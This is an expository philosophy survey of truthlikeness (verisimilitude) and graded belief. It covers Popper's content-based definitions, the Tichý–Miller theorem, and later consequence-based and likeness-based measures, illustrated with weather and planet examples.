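# Truthlikeness and graded belief: measuring how close hypotheses and credences come to the truth

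## Why closeness to the truth is not probability

Truthlikeness, or verisimilitude, is the closeness of a proposition to the whole truth about some question. The solar system has eight planets, so "nine" and "nine billion" are both wrong answers, but nine is much nearer. Among true answers, "between seven and nine" comes closer to the whole truth than "zero or more", which would be true whatever the number was. Graham Oddie and Gustavo Cevolani, who use these examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), also compare a truth with its negation. It is true that the number of planets is either less than nine or greater than nine, and the negation, "there are nine planets", is false. Yet the falsehood is arguably the better answer, because it misses by one, while the truth rules out only a single number.

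Karl Popper made the first serious attempt to define closeness to the truth in the early 1960s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers came to the subject late because they had long hoped for certainty, and by that standard a false theory was simply a failure. Most gave up that hope only in the latter half of the twentieth century. By then the history of science looked like a long series of refuted theories, each replaced by another that would later be refuted. Someone who takes this record seriously and still believes in scientific progress holds that inquiry aims at the truth (realism), that it has made progress towards that aim (optimism), and that our theories are false or very likely false, as their replacements will be (fallibilism). These three views are consistent only if one false theory can be closer to the truth than another, since otherwise replacing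 one false theory with another would not be progress.

The history of science seems to include pairs of false theories in which one is nearer the truth than the other. Physicists once took atoms to be fundamental, and later protons, neutrons and electrons. If the standard model of particle physics is right, both views are false, but the later one is surely nearer. A short survey on PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, gives an example from astronomy. Copernicus wrongly gave the planets circular orbits, but his model still seems better than Ptolemy's, and better than the true but nearly empty claim that planets move in orbits.

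Johansson (2016), in *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness*, argues that without such comparisons we cannot see the history of science as a development. According to the pessimistic induction, past theories turned out false, so present ones will too. Johansson is willing to grant this but finds it uninteresting, because what matters about an old theory is how far it was from the truth. Johansson also doubts that anyone will find a good formal measure of this distance, though many philosophers have kept looking for one.

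### Questions, answers and distances

Because closeness to the truth is always closeness to the truth about something, Oddie starts from a question in *What Accuracy Could Not Be*. The question divides the possibilities into mutually exclusive cells that together cover every case. Each cell is a complete answer, and the one true answer is the whole truth about the question.

Suppose that all that matters about tomorrow's weather in Boulder is whether it is hot and whether it rains. The question of what the weather will be then has four complete answers: hot and rainy, hot and dry, cold and rainy, and cold and dry (where "cold" means "not hot" and "dry" means "not rainy"). "It will be hot" is an incomplete answer, a disjunction of the two complete answers on which it is hot. There are eleven incomplete answers. Six leave two possibilities open, four leave three open, and one, the tautology,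 leaves all four open. The contradiction is not an answer because it rules out all four possibilities.

The usual measure of distance between two complete answers is city-block distance, which adds up their differences on each feature. For yes-or-no features, this is the number of features on which the answers disagree. Hot-and-rainy is at distance 1 from hot-and-dry and at distance 2 from cold-and-dry. If the four answers are the corners of a square, with neighbours differing in one feature, the distance between two answers is the number of sides on the shortest path between them. A third feature, windy or still, turns the square into a cube with eight corners and a greatest distance of 3. Pavel Tichý used this three-feature weather example in a 1974 paper, and philosophers have argued over it ever since. The planet example has only one feature, a number, so the distance is the plain difference.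 Nine is 1 away from the truth, and nine billion is 8,999,999,992 away.

The features need not count equally. If temperature matters twice as much as rain, then, as Oddie notes, cold-and-rainy is twice as far from hot-and-rainy as hot-and-dry is. The city-block measure works with any such weights, but they have to be chosen separately.

### What credence measures instead

A credence is a degree of belief, represented by a probability between 0 and 1. An inquirer's credences in the complete answers sum to 1, and the credence in an incomplete answer is the total for the complete answers it leaves open. The textbook rule for learning is conditionalization, which says that an inquirer who learns evidence E should adopt, as the new credence in a hypothesis H, the old credence in H given E.

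$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P_{\text{old}}(H \mid E) = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(H \wedge E)}{P_{\text{old}}(E)}$$

In practice, one removes the possibilities that E excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Not every advocate of probability accepts this rule. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Richard Jeffrey sets it out and adds that he isn't a Bayesian if being one means following it. But most of the arguments about graded belief assume it.

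Suppose tomorrow will in fact be hot, rainy and windy. A forecaster with no information gives each of the eight possibilities a credence of 1/8, and then learns from a reliable source that it will be windy.

| Possibility | Distance from the truth | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy, windy (true) | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| hot, rainy, still | 1 | 1/8 | 0 |
| hot, dry, windy | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
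| cold, rainy, windy | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| hot, dry, still | 2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| cold, rainy, still | 2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| cold, dry, windy | 2 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| cold, dry, still | 3 | 1/8 | 0 |

The forecaster's credence in "hot, rainy and still" has dropped to zero, while the credence in "cold, dry and windy" has risen to 1/4, even though the first answer gets two features right and the second gets only one. Further evidence cannot raise the first credence again, because conditionalization rescales credences and a rescaled zero is still zero. The forecaster is right to be certain that "hot, rainy and still" is false, but a credence of zero doesn't show how false it is.

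A hypothesis can be close to the truth even when we are certain it is false. We know that there are eight planets in the solar system, so "there are seven" has probability 0. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness* points out, no other false answer is closer to the truth.

Tautologies are at the other end of the scale. "The number of planets is zero or more" has probability 1 for everybody, on any evidence, but carries almost no information. In the weather cube, a tautology leaves open all eight corners, which lie at distances 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 from the truth, for an average of 1.5. If we score an incomplete answer by that average (one proposal among several), the false answer "hot, rainy and still", at distance 1, is closer to the truth than the tautology.

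Between these extremes, hypotheses that are closer to the truth are often less probable. Before the news about the wind, the forecaster gives "hot" a credence of 1/2, "hot and rainy" 1/4 and "hot, rainy and windy" 1/8. Each step adds a truth and halves the probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness* makes the general point that the whole truth is the least probable of all the truths, since it goes furthest beyond the evidence. Popper took this as a reason to value bold, improbable theories. But improbability is no better as a guide to closeness, since "cold, dry and still" also starts at 1/8 and is wrong about all three features of the weather.

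People confuse truthlikeness with probability partly because "likely" once meant "like the truth". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the mistake to two slips. One is to confuse how far a proposition seems true on the evidence, which is a matter of probability, with how similar it is to the truth, which doesn't depend on the evidence. The other is to confuse being true with being the truth. For example, "zero or more planets" is true, but nobody would offer it as the truth about the planets. Johansson illustrates the difference between probability and truthlikeness with the statement "It is somewhat cloudy". One can say that the statement is probably true, or that it probably has only a high degree of truthlikeness, which implies that it is probably not quite true. "Probably" means the same in both remarks, but it applies to the statement's truth in the first and to its degree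 of truthlikeness in the second. So one can have credences about how close a statement is to the truth, and much of the later work depends on this.

Closeness to the truth and probability are not always easy to keep apart in practice. Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, considers a house full of able-bodied people who have 90 legs in total, and judges that "94" is much closer to the truth than "91" because everyone knows that legs come in pairs. That verdict seems doubtful. An odd number is a silly guess because we can tell in advance that it is false, and that looks like a fact about its probability. Numerically, 91 is still closer to 90. One could defend the verdict by measuring distance in pairs of legs instead of single legs, but then the verdict depends on which features we choose to measure.

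Closeness to the truth also differs from the degrees of truth that some philosophers attribute to vague statements. Suppose Alan is exactly 179 cm tall. "Alan is 178 cm tall" is precise and clearly false, so its degree of truth is zero, even though it is off by only one centimetre. "Alan is tall" is a borderline claim that leans towards true, so it has a higher degree of truth, if there are such degrees, but it gives far less information about his height.

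### Three problems

The literature splits the subject into a logical, an epistemic and a value problem.

The logical problem is to define closeness to the truth. Popper's own definition, which counted a theory's true and false consequences, failed. On the cube, city-block distance measures how close a complete answer is to the truth, but incomplete answers need a further rule. "It will be hot" leaves open four corners, at distances 0, 1, 1 and 2 from the truth, and its score could depend on the nearest, the farthest or the average. If it depends on the nearest, all truths score the same, including the tautology. If it depends on the farthest, no falsehood scores worse than the tautology. The average avoids both results, but it sometimes puts a stronger truth further from the whole truth than a weaker one, which Popper's followers regard as a serious fault. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner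 have argued that there is no objective way to choose among such rules.

Even with a perfect definition of truthlikeness, an inquirer who does not know the truth cannot directly measure a hypothesis's distance from it. This is the epistemic problem. Sceptics argue that if we can find out the truth, we don't need truthlikeness, and if we can't, we have no way to find out how truthlike our theories are either. Collecting truths does not solve the problem, because learning a new truth can leave us further from the whole truth. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an inquirer who believes that there are either 7 planets or 100 learns, correctly, that there are more than 7, and so concludes that there are 100, which is further from the truth. A more promising reply is that we often estimate quantities we cannot observe. Nobody sees a coin's bias, but a run of tosses supports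 a good estimate of it. Credences over the possible truths can similarly support an estimate of a hypothesis's distance from the actual truth.

The remaining problem, the value problem, is to explain why being close to the truth is worthwhile. Nearly true beliefs are often nearly as useful as true ones, but not always. To show how familiar the notion of closeness to the truth is, Johansson uses the example of a bus that leaves at 18.30, where "18.40" is nearer the truth than "19.00". A passenger who relies on either time will still miss the bus. Beliefs may also have value apart from their usefulness. Physicists spent billions looking for the Higgs boson, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the value of the discovery to its effect on our beliefs, with any practical benefit as an extra. If beliefs can have this purely cognitive value, it seems natural that being sure there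 are nine planets should have more of it than being sure there are nine billion. In the handbook chapter *Truthlikeness*, Oddie says the three problems belong together because the concept would have no practical use without some way of estimating truthlikeness, and little theoretical interest without an account of its value.

Credences as well as hypotheses can be close to the truth. Mărginean contrasts having a credence of 0.9 in something true, which is slightly short of certainty, with believing that there are ten planets, which is slightly wrong in content. Five programmes have developed around these ideas. Popper and his successors compare theories by their true and false content. Ilkka Niiniluoto and others estimate a hypothesis's closeness to the truth by averaging its closeness to each possible truth, weighted by the credence in that possibility. A third programme deals with cases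 in which the truth is itself a probability distribution, a set of chances. A fourth assigns ordinary credences to the claim that a hypothesis is closer to the truth than its rivals, rather than to the claim that it is true. Epistemic utility theorists score the credences themselves for accuracy. The programmes differ on how to treat a hypothesis that the evidence has refuted, and on whether a ranking by closeness survives when someone describes the same possibilities in different basic terms. They also differ on whether a score can reward nearness to the truth without sometimes giving people reason to change their credences when they have learned nothing new, and on whether an inquirer who has some credence in every hypothesis must still accept one as the answer.

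## Counting true and false content: Popper and his successors

Popper came to truthlikeness through his view of what scientists want. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) agrees that science searches for truth, but thinks that truth alone is too easy to get. "Twice two equals four" is true, but scientists want answers to their problems, and it doesn't help anyone solve a hard problem in topology. A theory that explains a great deal must also rule out a great deal, which makes it improbable. Popper therefore prefers a bold conjecture about an interesting problem, even one that soon turns out to be false, to a list of irrelevant truisms.

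But bold theories tend to fail, and if tests refute one after another, it isn't obvious what the series has achieved. Popper had sometimes said that science gets nearer to the truth, though always with "a twinge of bad conscience", because the phrase seemed vague and metaphysical. He stopped worrying when he noticed that we naturally say that one theory corresponds to the facts better than another. We say this, for example, when a newer theory explains more facts than an older one, makes more precise claims that survive more precise tests, or passes tests that the older one failed. In all the cases Popper lists, the newer theory has more content, so he tried to define closeness to the truth by combining truth with content.

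### Popper's comparative definition

The content of a statement, in Popper's sense, is the class of all its logical consequences. A true statement has only true consequences, but a false one always has some of each. "It always rains on Sundays" is false, yet it implies that it rained last Sunday, which may be true. Popper calls the true consequences of a theory its truth content and the false ones its falsity content. If we write these as $A_T$ and $A_F$ for a theory A, then A is closer to the truth than B when

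$$B_T \subseteq A_T \quad \text{and} \quad A_F \subseteq B_F,$$

with at least one of the two inclusions strict. In other words, A has all of B's true consequences and no false consequences that B lacks, and it does strictly better on one of the two counts. If the contents don't nest in this way, the definition leaves the theories unranked.

The definition works well for true theories. Suppose again that tomorrow will be hot, rainy and windy. The whole truth ranks first, "hot and rainy" ranks above "hot", and the tautology ranks last. The definition also ranks some true theories above false ones. "Hot and rainy" ranks above "hot, rainy and still" because it keeps all the true consequences of the longer statement and drops the false ones.

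Popper, however, was mainly interested in comparing false theories, and his example is Newton's theory and Kepler's. Newton's theory predicted deviations from Kepler's laws, and astronomers found them, so it avoids at least those errors. It also keeps what was right in Kepler's laws, which follow from it as a first approximation. Popper concludes that Newton's theory is closer to the truth than Kepler's, even though later physics refuted it.

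Popper says we don't know whether one theory is closer to the truth than another in this sense. We guess, and then we criticise the guess. If one theory has passed tests that another failed, this may be a good indication that it has less falsity content and no less truth content. Popper deliberately gives no probability that the comparison is correct.

### The Tichý–Miller theorem

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on Popper's definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another. Oddie's *Popper on Truthlikeness* (1986) also cites a 1974 paper by Harris, and notes that Carl Hempel had proved a slightly narrower result in 1970 without publishing it. Oddie and Cevolani's *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (2022) gives a short proof that one false theory cannot improve on another by adding truths or by removing falsehoods.

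Suppose A has a true consequence *a* that B lacks. Since A is false, it also has some false consequence *f*. The conjunction "*a* and *f*" then follows from A, and it is false because *f* is false. It doesn't follow from B, because B would then also imply *a*. So A's falsity content is not contained in B's.

Suppose instead that A avoids one of B's errors, so that B has a false consequence *g* that A lacks. Let *f* again be a false consequence of A, and consider "if *f*, then *g*". Logicians count such a conditional as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Here *f* is false, so the conditional is true. It follows from *g*, and therefore from B. But it can't follow from A, because A implies *f* and would then imply *g* as well. So B has a true consequence that A lacks.

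The weather cube illustrates both steps. Let A be "hot, rainy and still", which contains one error, and let B be "cold, dry and still", which contains three. A has the true consequence "hot", which B lacks, but A also implies the falsehood "hot and still", which B doesn't. A lacks B's false consequence "cold", but it also lacks B's consequence "if it is still, it is cold", which is true because tomorrow will be windy. The definition therefore leaves A and B unranked.

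Counting consequences works no better than checking whether one set contains the other. If we treat logically equivalent sentences as one, the cube allows 256 propositions. Each of the seven false complete answers has 64 true consequences and 64 false ones, however many features of the weather it gets wrong.

The theorem also applies to Newton's and Kepler's theories if both are false, so the definition can't support Popper's own example. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025), which calls his reaction disappointing, Popper responded that a precise definition wasn't necessary. This reply is awkward because he had offered the definition to show that "nearer to the truth" was not a vague idea. Most philosophers now regard the definition as untenable, though Cevolani and Festa's *Approaching deterministic and probabilistic truth* (2021) cites Kit Fine's qualified 2019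 defence of it.

### Popper's numerical measure

Popper also proposed a measure that gives every theory a degree of truthlikeness:

$$Vs(a) = Ct_T(a) - Ct_F(a)$$

Here $Ct_T$ measures truth content and $Ct_F$ measures falsity content. Popper measures the content of a statement by its improbability, $Ct(a) = 1 - p(a)$, where $p$ is logical probability. On the cube, $p$ gives each of the eight possibilities 1/8, whatever the evidence.

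To apply the formula, let $a_T$ be the strongest truth that follows from *a*. It leaves open everything that *a* leaves open, together with the actual possibility. The amount of truth content is then the content of $a_T$. The amount of falsity content is what *a* adds to $a_T$, which we can measure by how improbable *a* is given $a_T$:

$$Ct_T(a) = 1 - p(a_T), \qquad Ct_F(a) = 1 - p(a \mid a_T)$$

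If *a* is the whole truth, $a_T$ is the same statement, with probability 1/8. Its truth content is 7/8 and its falsity content is 0, so it scores 7/8. The tautology has no content of either kind, so it scores 0. If *a* is a false complete answer, such as "hot, rainy and still", $a_T$ leaves open only that answer and the truth. The probability of $a_T$ is then 1/4, so the truth content of *a* is 3/4. Given $a_T$, *a* has probability 1/2, so its falsity content is 1/2. Its score is 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4.

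The measure therefore allows an informative falsehood to score higher than the tautology, which the comparative definition does not. But the score for "hot, rainy and still" doesn't reflect the fact that it contains only one error. "Cold, dry and still" is wrong on all three counts and also scores 1/4. Even more strangely, "cold and dry" scores 7/24, slightly more than "hot, rainy and still", although it gets nothing right and leaves the wind open.

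The measure gives these results because it considers only how many possibilities a statement leaves open and whether the truth is among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards this as the basic fault of accounts that rely on content and truth value alone. On such an account, "there are eight planets" would be equally truthlike whether there were nine planets or a thousand. Popper wrote that a theory whose numerical claims are false but nearer the true values has more verisimilitude, but neither of his definitions gives this result.

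### Truth content alone and the child's play objection

Since the theorem depends on comparing truths and falsehoods together, we can avoid it by comparing only truth contents, as Popper was tempted to do. A is then closer to the truth than B if A has all of B's true consequences and some more. This definition ranks some false theories, but only by logical strength.

The conditional from the Tichý–Miller proof shows why. Suppose that A and B are false and that A has all of B's true consequences. Let *f* be a false consequence of A. For any consequence *b* of B, "if *f*, then *b*" is true because *f* is false, and it follows from B because *b* does. So it also follows from A. Since A implies *f*, A also implies *b*. A therefore implies everything that B implies, including B's false consequences.

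It follows that one can improve any false theory by adding claims to it, no matter how wild. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "there are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" is closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". On the cube, "cold" improves when we add "dry" and improves again when we add "still", at which point it is wrong about everything. Philosophers call this the child's play objection, because getting closer to the truth would be child's play for anyone who already held a false theory. (The encyclopedia adds that no falsehood can beat the tautology on this definition, but that seems to be a slip. "Hot, rainy and still" has the true consequence "hot", which the tautology lacks.)

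### Comparing possibilities

Miller and Theo Kuipers kept the idea of content but stopped counting sentences. They identify a proposition with the set of possibilities it leaves open, and measure the distance between two propositions by their symmetric difference, the possibilities that belong to one set and not the other:

$$A \,\Delta\, B = (A - B) \cup (B - A)$$

One can compare these differences by inclusion or by size. If the target is the single actual possibility, a true statement differs from the target by every other possibility it leaves open, and a false statement differs by every possibility it leaves open plus the actual one, which it excludes. Measured by size, the whole truth is at distance 0, "hot" at 3 and the tautology at 7.

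This gives a genuine distance between any two propositions, and stronger truths are always closer to the whole truth than weaker ones. But every false complete answer is at distance 2, so "cold, dry and still" counts as exactly as close to the truth as "hot, rainy and still", and closer than the true statement "hot". The child's play objection also applies again, because strengthening a false statement removes possibilities and so reduces its distance from the truth.

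The objection has less force if the target contains several possibilities. Kuipers applies the idea mainly to laws, where the target is the set of things that can happen. Suppose the climate of a valley allows exactly the four hot kinds of weather. The theory that only rainy weather can occur there makes four mistakes, because it allows two cold kinds that can't occur and excludes two hot, dry kinds that can. If we strengthen it to "only cold and rainy weather", it makes six. Strengthening a false theory can add mistakes here because the theory may still allow some of the possibilities in the target, whereas a false theory has already excluded a target that is a single actual possibility. But the measure still treats all wrongly allowed possibilities alike, however much they resemble those that can occur.

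### Relevant consequences

Another group of repairs returns to consequences but counts fewer of them. Once we have counted the true consequence "hot" in a theory's favour and the false consequence "dry" against it, there seems little reason to count "if it is cold, it is dry" as a further success. The Tichý–Miller proof relies on artificial sentences like this one.

The difficulty is deciding which consequences to leave out. Mongin (1990) argues that if we keep only those that bear on a chosen problem, Popper's comparison still fails when one theory entails the other, because the stronger theory has all the weaker one's consequences within the problem, false as well as true. We could keep only basic sentences, such as "hot" and "dry", but that loses information. For example, it can't distinguish "hot or rainy" from "cold or dry", because neither implies any basic sentence. A good rule should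 keep enough consequences for us to reconstruct the theory.

Schurz and Weingartner's rule does this for simple languages such as the weather language. Their relevant consequences are basic sentences and disjunctions of basic sentences, except those that merely weaken something the theory already implies. This blocks both steps of the theorem. "Hot and still" is a conjunction, so we split it into "hot" and "still" and count each separately. "If it is still, it is cold" amounts to "windy or cold", which merely weakens "cold", so it doesn't count for a theory that already implies "cold".

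With these exclusions, Popper's comparison gives sensible results. "Hot and dry" is closer to the truth than "dry", and "dry" is closer than "cold and dry", so adding an error to a false theory no longer improves it. Gemes (2007), in *Verisimilitude and content*, proposes a similar repair that stays close to Popper's definition but replaces consequences with a new account of a theory's content. Gemes claims that it has some advantages over Schurz and Weingartner's version.

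The comparative form of the relevant-consequence account still can't rank any false theory above any true one, including the tautology, because every false theory has a false relevant consequence and no true theory does. In 2010 Schurz and Weingartner responded by giving each relevant consequence a numerical weight and adding up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this requires a finite number of consequences, and that the approach as a whole needs extending to the richer languages scientists use to state theories. The choice of basic sentences also depends on the language we use to describe the possibilities.

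### Partial consequences

Cevolani and Festa started from the basic sentences, which Schurz and Weingartner had found too few. In earlier work with Vincenzo Crupi, they scored a theory by the number of true basic sentences it implies minus the number of false ones, divided by the number of features. "Hot, rainy and still" gets (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3, and "cold, dry and still" gets −1. But "hot or rainy" gets 0 because it implies no basic sentence. "Cold or dry or still", which excludes only the truth, gets 0 for the same reason.

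Cevolani and Festa (2018), in *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness*, fix this by allowing a theory to imply a basic sentence to some degree. (Their weather is cold, rainy and windy, so "hot" and "cold" trade places in the examples here.) "Hot or rainy" leaves open six possibilities, and four of them are hot. It thus raises the logical probability of "hot" from 1/2 to 2/3. In general, the information that a theory *h* gives about a basic sentence *b* is

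$$inf(h,b) = 2\left(m(b \mid h) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where *m* is logical probability. This is 1 if *h* implies *b*, 0 if *h* makes no difference to it, and −1 if *h* rules it out. A theory's truthlikeness is the information it gives in favour of true basic sentences, minus the information it gives in favour of false ones, divided by the number of features. "Hot or rainy" gives 1/3 for "hot", 1/3 for "rainy" and nothing about the wind, so it scores 2/9, or about 0.22. "Cold or dry or still" gives 1/7 for each of three falsehoods and scores about −0.14.

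The table compares this measure with Popper's and with the symmetric difference. For the symmetric difference, smaller numbers are better.

| Statement | Popper's measure | Symmetric difference | Partial consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy and windy (the truth) | 0.88 | 0 | 1.00 |
| hot and rainy | 0.75 | 1 | 0.67 |
| hot | 0.50 | 3 | 0.33 |
| tautology | 0.00 | 7 | 0.00 |
| hot, rainy and still | 0.25 | 2 | 0.33 |
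| cold, dry and windy | 0.25 | 2 | −0.33 |
| cold, dry and still | 0.25 | 2 | −1.00 |
| cold and dry | 0.29 | 3 | −0.67 |
| cold | 0.18 | 5 | −0.33 |

Only the last column distinguishes one error from three. It also penalises adding "dry" to "cold", so it avoids the child's play objection.

Cevolani and Festa then prove that their partial-consequence measure ranks all propositions exactly as Tichý and Oddie's averaging measure does, even though Tichý and Oddie started from distances between possibilities and ignored consequences. We can see why by drawing a grid with a row for each possibility a theory leaves open, a column for each feature of the weather, and a tick wherever a possibility matches the actual weather on a feature. The averaging measure counts the ticks row by row and the partial-consequence measure counts them column by column, so the totals must agree. At least in this simple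 setting, Popper's idea of balancing true information against false can lead to the same ranking as the rival idea of likeness to the actual world.

The agreement conflicts with the view of Popper's followers that a stronger truth is always closer to the whole truth than a weaker one. "Hot or dry" implies "hot or dry or windy", and both are true. On the partial-consequence measure, the stronger statement scores 0 because its information in favour of "hot" and "dry" cancels out, while the weaker one scores about 0.05. Schurz and Weingartner's weighted measure ranks the stronger statement higher, giving it 1/6 and the weaker one 1/9.

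Which is right depends on what we want the score to measure. The weaker statement allows one extra possibility, "cold, rainy and windy", which is only one error away from the truth. Allowing it should raise the score if we are measuring how good the remaining possibilities are on average, but not if we are measuring how much of the truth a statement conveys, since the stronger statement conveys everything the weaker one does. Cevolani and Festa keep Popper's principle only for special cases. On their measure, adding a true conjunct to a conjunction of true basic sentences always raises the score, and adding a true disjunct to a disjunction of true basic sentences always lowers it.

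Philosophers also disagree about whether weakening a falsehood brings it closer to the truth. Cevolani and Festa's measure rates "cold or still" above "cold", because both convey only false information and the disjunction conveys less of it. Schurz and Weingartner agree. Niiniluoto told Cevolani and Festa that he sees no improvement, because the best possibility left open is one error from the truth in either case and the disjunction is less informative.

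### Agreement with the truth

In their 2021 paper Cevolani and Festa go further and describe a theory by the list of probabilities it gives to the basic features of the world. The similarity between two theories on one feature is 1 minus the difference between their probabilities for it, and their overall similarity is the average over all features. Truthlikeness is then similarity to the truth:

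$$vs(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 - |p_h(t_i) - p_t(t_i)|\bigr)$$

Here $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the true basic sentences, $p_h$ gives the theory's probabilities for them, and $p_t$ gives their true probabilities. If the truth is an ordinary description of the facts, every $p_t(t_i)$ is 1, and the score is the average probability the theory gives the true basic sentences. "Hot, rainy and still" scores 2/3 and the tautology 1/2. The score reproduces the partial-consequence ranking on a scale from 0 to 1.

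Unlike Popper's definitions, the formula also applies when the theory is a set of credences or the truth is a set of chances. If it rains, a forecaster who gave rain a probability of 0.8 scores 0.8, and one who gave it 0.3 scores 0.3. If the truth is that 90 per cent of days are rainy, the flat prediction "rain" scores 0.9 and "no rain" scores 0.1.

Cevolani and Festa add an optional penalty for disagreement about which outcome is more likely. Forecasts of a 90 and a 60 per cent chance of rain differ by as much as forecasts of 65 and 35 per cent, but only the second pair disagree about whether rain is more likely than not. The penalty multiplies the similarity of such a pair by a factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 0 makes forecasts of 51 and 49 per cent completely dissimilar, which they admit is rather drastic.

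The measure can't capture a connection between features. "It will be hot if and only if it rains" is true of tomorrow's weather and excludes half of the possibilities. But it leaves "hot", "rainy" and "windy" each with a probability of 1/2, so it scores 1/2, the same as its false negation and the tautology. Popper's numerical measure, despite its faults, gives the true statement 0.5, its negation about 0.18 and the tautology 0.

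## Averaging distance over the possible truths

Popper's measures don't distinguish one error from three, because they don't account for how closely the possibilities a statement leaves open resemble the actual one. In the mid-1970s, Pavel Tichý and Risto Hilpinen independently proposed that a statement is close to the truth when the possibilities it leaves open closely resemble the actual one. Graham Oddie and Ilkka Niiniluoto each wrote a book developing this idea in the 1980s, and philosophers now call it the likeness approach.

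The approach needs a measure of distance between complete answers and a rule that extends it to incomplete ones. Since researchers don't know which complete answer is true, it also needs a way to estimate how far an answer is from the truth.

### Distances between complete answers

City-block distance is enough for the weather, but scientists often propose generalisations, such as "all swans are white", that aren't about the features of a single day. Niiniluoto (2021), in *Approaching probabilistic laws*, describes how the likeness approach handles them. The words "swan" and "white" sort everything into four kinds: white swans, swans of other colours, white things that aren't swans, and all the rest. Philosophers call a complete answer to the question "which of these kinds exist?" a constituent. At least one kind must exist, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 constituents. "All swans are white" is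 an incomplete answer because it rules out swans of other colours but leaves open which of the seven remaining constituents is true.

The simplest distance between two constituents is the share of kinds on which they disagree. All four kinds actually exist, so a constituent that omits only the non-white swans is at distance 1/4 from the truth. This measure treats all errors alike. In 1976 Niiniluoto proposed variants that also depend on how similar the kinds are. On one of them, "all ravens are grey" is closer to the truth than "all ravens are white", presumably because grey is more like black than white is.

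Tichý instead linked each kind in one constituent to a kind in the other and averaged the distances between linked kinds, choosing the links that made this average smallest. Niiniluoto objects that this treats a constituent as a list of the kinds of things that exist, when it also rules out all other kinds. Suppose the world contained only white swans and non-white things that aren't swans. A constituent with white swans alone would be wrong about one kind out of four, while a constituent with only non-white swans and white things that aren't swans would be wrong about all four. Yet if the distance between two kinds is the share of predicates on which they differ, Tichý's measure puts both constituents at distance 1/2 from the truth.

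### From complete answers to incomplete ones

Hilpinen compared statements by the nearest and the farthest possibility they leave open. One statement is closer to the truth than another if it does at least as well on both counts and better on one. This ranks some falsehoods above others but never ranks a falsehood above a truth, since every truth leaves open a possibility at distance 0. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Newton's theory, which is false, would then be no closer to the truth than a tautology.

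Niiniluoto avoided this in 1977 by taking the midpoint between the nearest and farthest distances, which gives the min-max measure. Tichý and Oddie average the distances of all the possibilities that a statement leaves open. Niiniluoto later preferred a measure called min-sum, which Kuipers, in *A coherent trio of, distance and size based, measures*, writes in this form:

$$d_{ms}(A) = \gamma \min_{x \in A} d(x,t) \; + \; \gamma' \, \frac{\sum_{x \in A} d(x,t)}{\sum_{x \in U} d(x,t)}$$

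Here *t* is the true complete answer, *U* is the set of all complete answers, and *d* is distance on a scale from 0 to 1. The first term measures how far A is from being true, so it is 0 whenever A is true. The second term grows with each false possibility that A leaves open, and by more if that possibility is far from *t*. This penalises uninformative statements. The user chooses the weights γ and γ′. Niiniluoto sets them at 2/3 and 1/3 in an example about swans, and the table below uses the same values.

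Suppose again that the truth is "hot, rainy and windy". The possibilities that "hot" leaves open are at distances 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the midpoint and the average are both 1. For min-sum, the first term is 0. The four distances add up to 4, out of a total of 12 for the whole cube, so the score is 1/3 × 4/12 = 0.11. Smaller numbers are better in every column, but the min-sum scores are on a different scale from the others.

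| Statement | Min-max | Average | Min-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy and windy (the truth) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| hot and rainy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| hot | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| hot or rainy | 1.0 | 1.17 | 0.19 |
| tautology | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| the truth, or else cold and dry | 1.5 | 1.67 | 0.14 |
| the truth, or else cold, dry and still | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| hot, rainy and still | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
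| hot and dry | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.31 |
| cold | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.44 |
| cold and dry | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.58 |
| cold, dry and still | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

Min-max and the average agree on every simple conjunction, because the distances are spread evenly around their midpoint. They differ only when a statement leaves open possibilities whose distances are spread unevenly. The encyclopedia gives the averages for "hot" and "cold" as 1.3 and 1.7, and suggests that its list of nine statements favours averaging over min-max. The correct figures are 1 and 2, and with these the two measures agree on all nine.

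Each measure gives some strange results. Min-max puts "hot", "hot or rainy" and "hot or rainy or windy" at the same distance from the truth, although all three are true and "hot" is the most informative. They get the same distance because the nearest possibility each allows is at distance 0 and the farthest is at distance 2.

The average ranks some truths below the tautology. "The truth, or else cold and dry" is true and excludes five of the eight possibilities, but two of the three it leaves open are far from the truth. Mărginean considers this failure to reward informative truths the main problem with the measure. Kuipers points out that the average also takes no account of how many possibilities a falsehood leaves open. "Hot, with either rain or wind but not both" scores 1, the same as "hot, rainy and still", though it is less definite and no nearer to being true. Min-sum gives them 0.28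 and 0.25.

Min-sum always ranks a stronger truth above a weaker one that it implies, but it also rewards strength when neither truth implies the other. For example, it puts "the truth, or else cold, dry and still" closer to the truth than "hot". This ranking is hard to justify, because someone who believes the first statement thinks the weather will be either exactly as it turns out or the complete opposite, while someone who believes "hot" is right about one feature and has no view on the rest.

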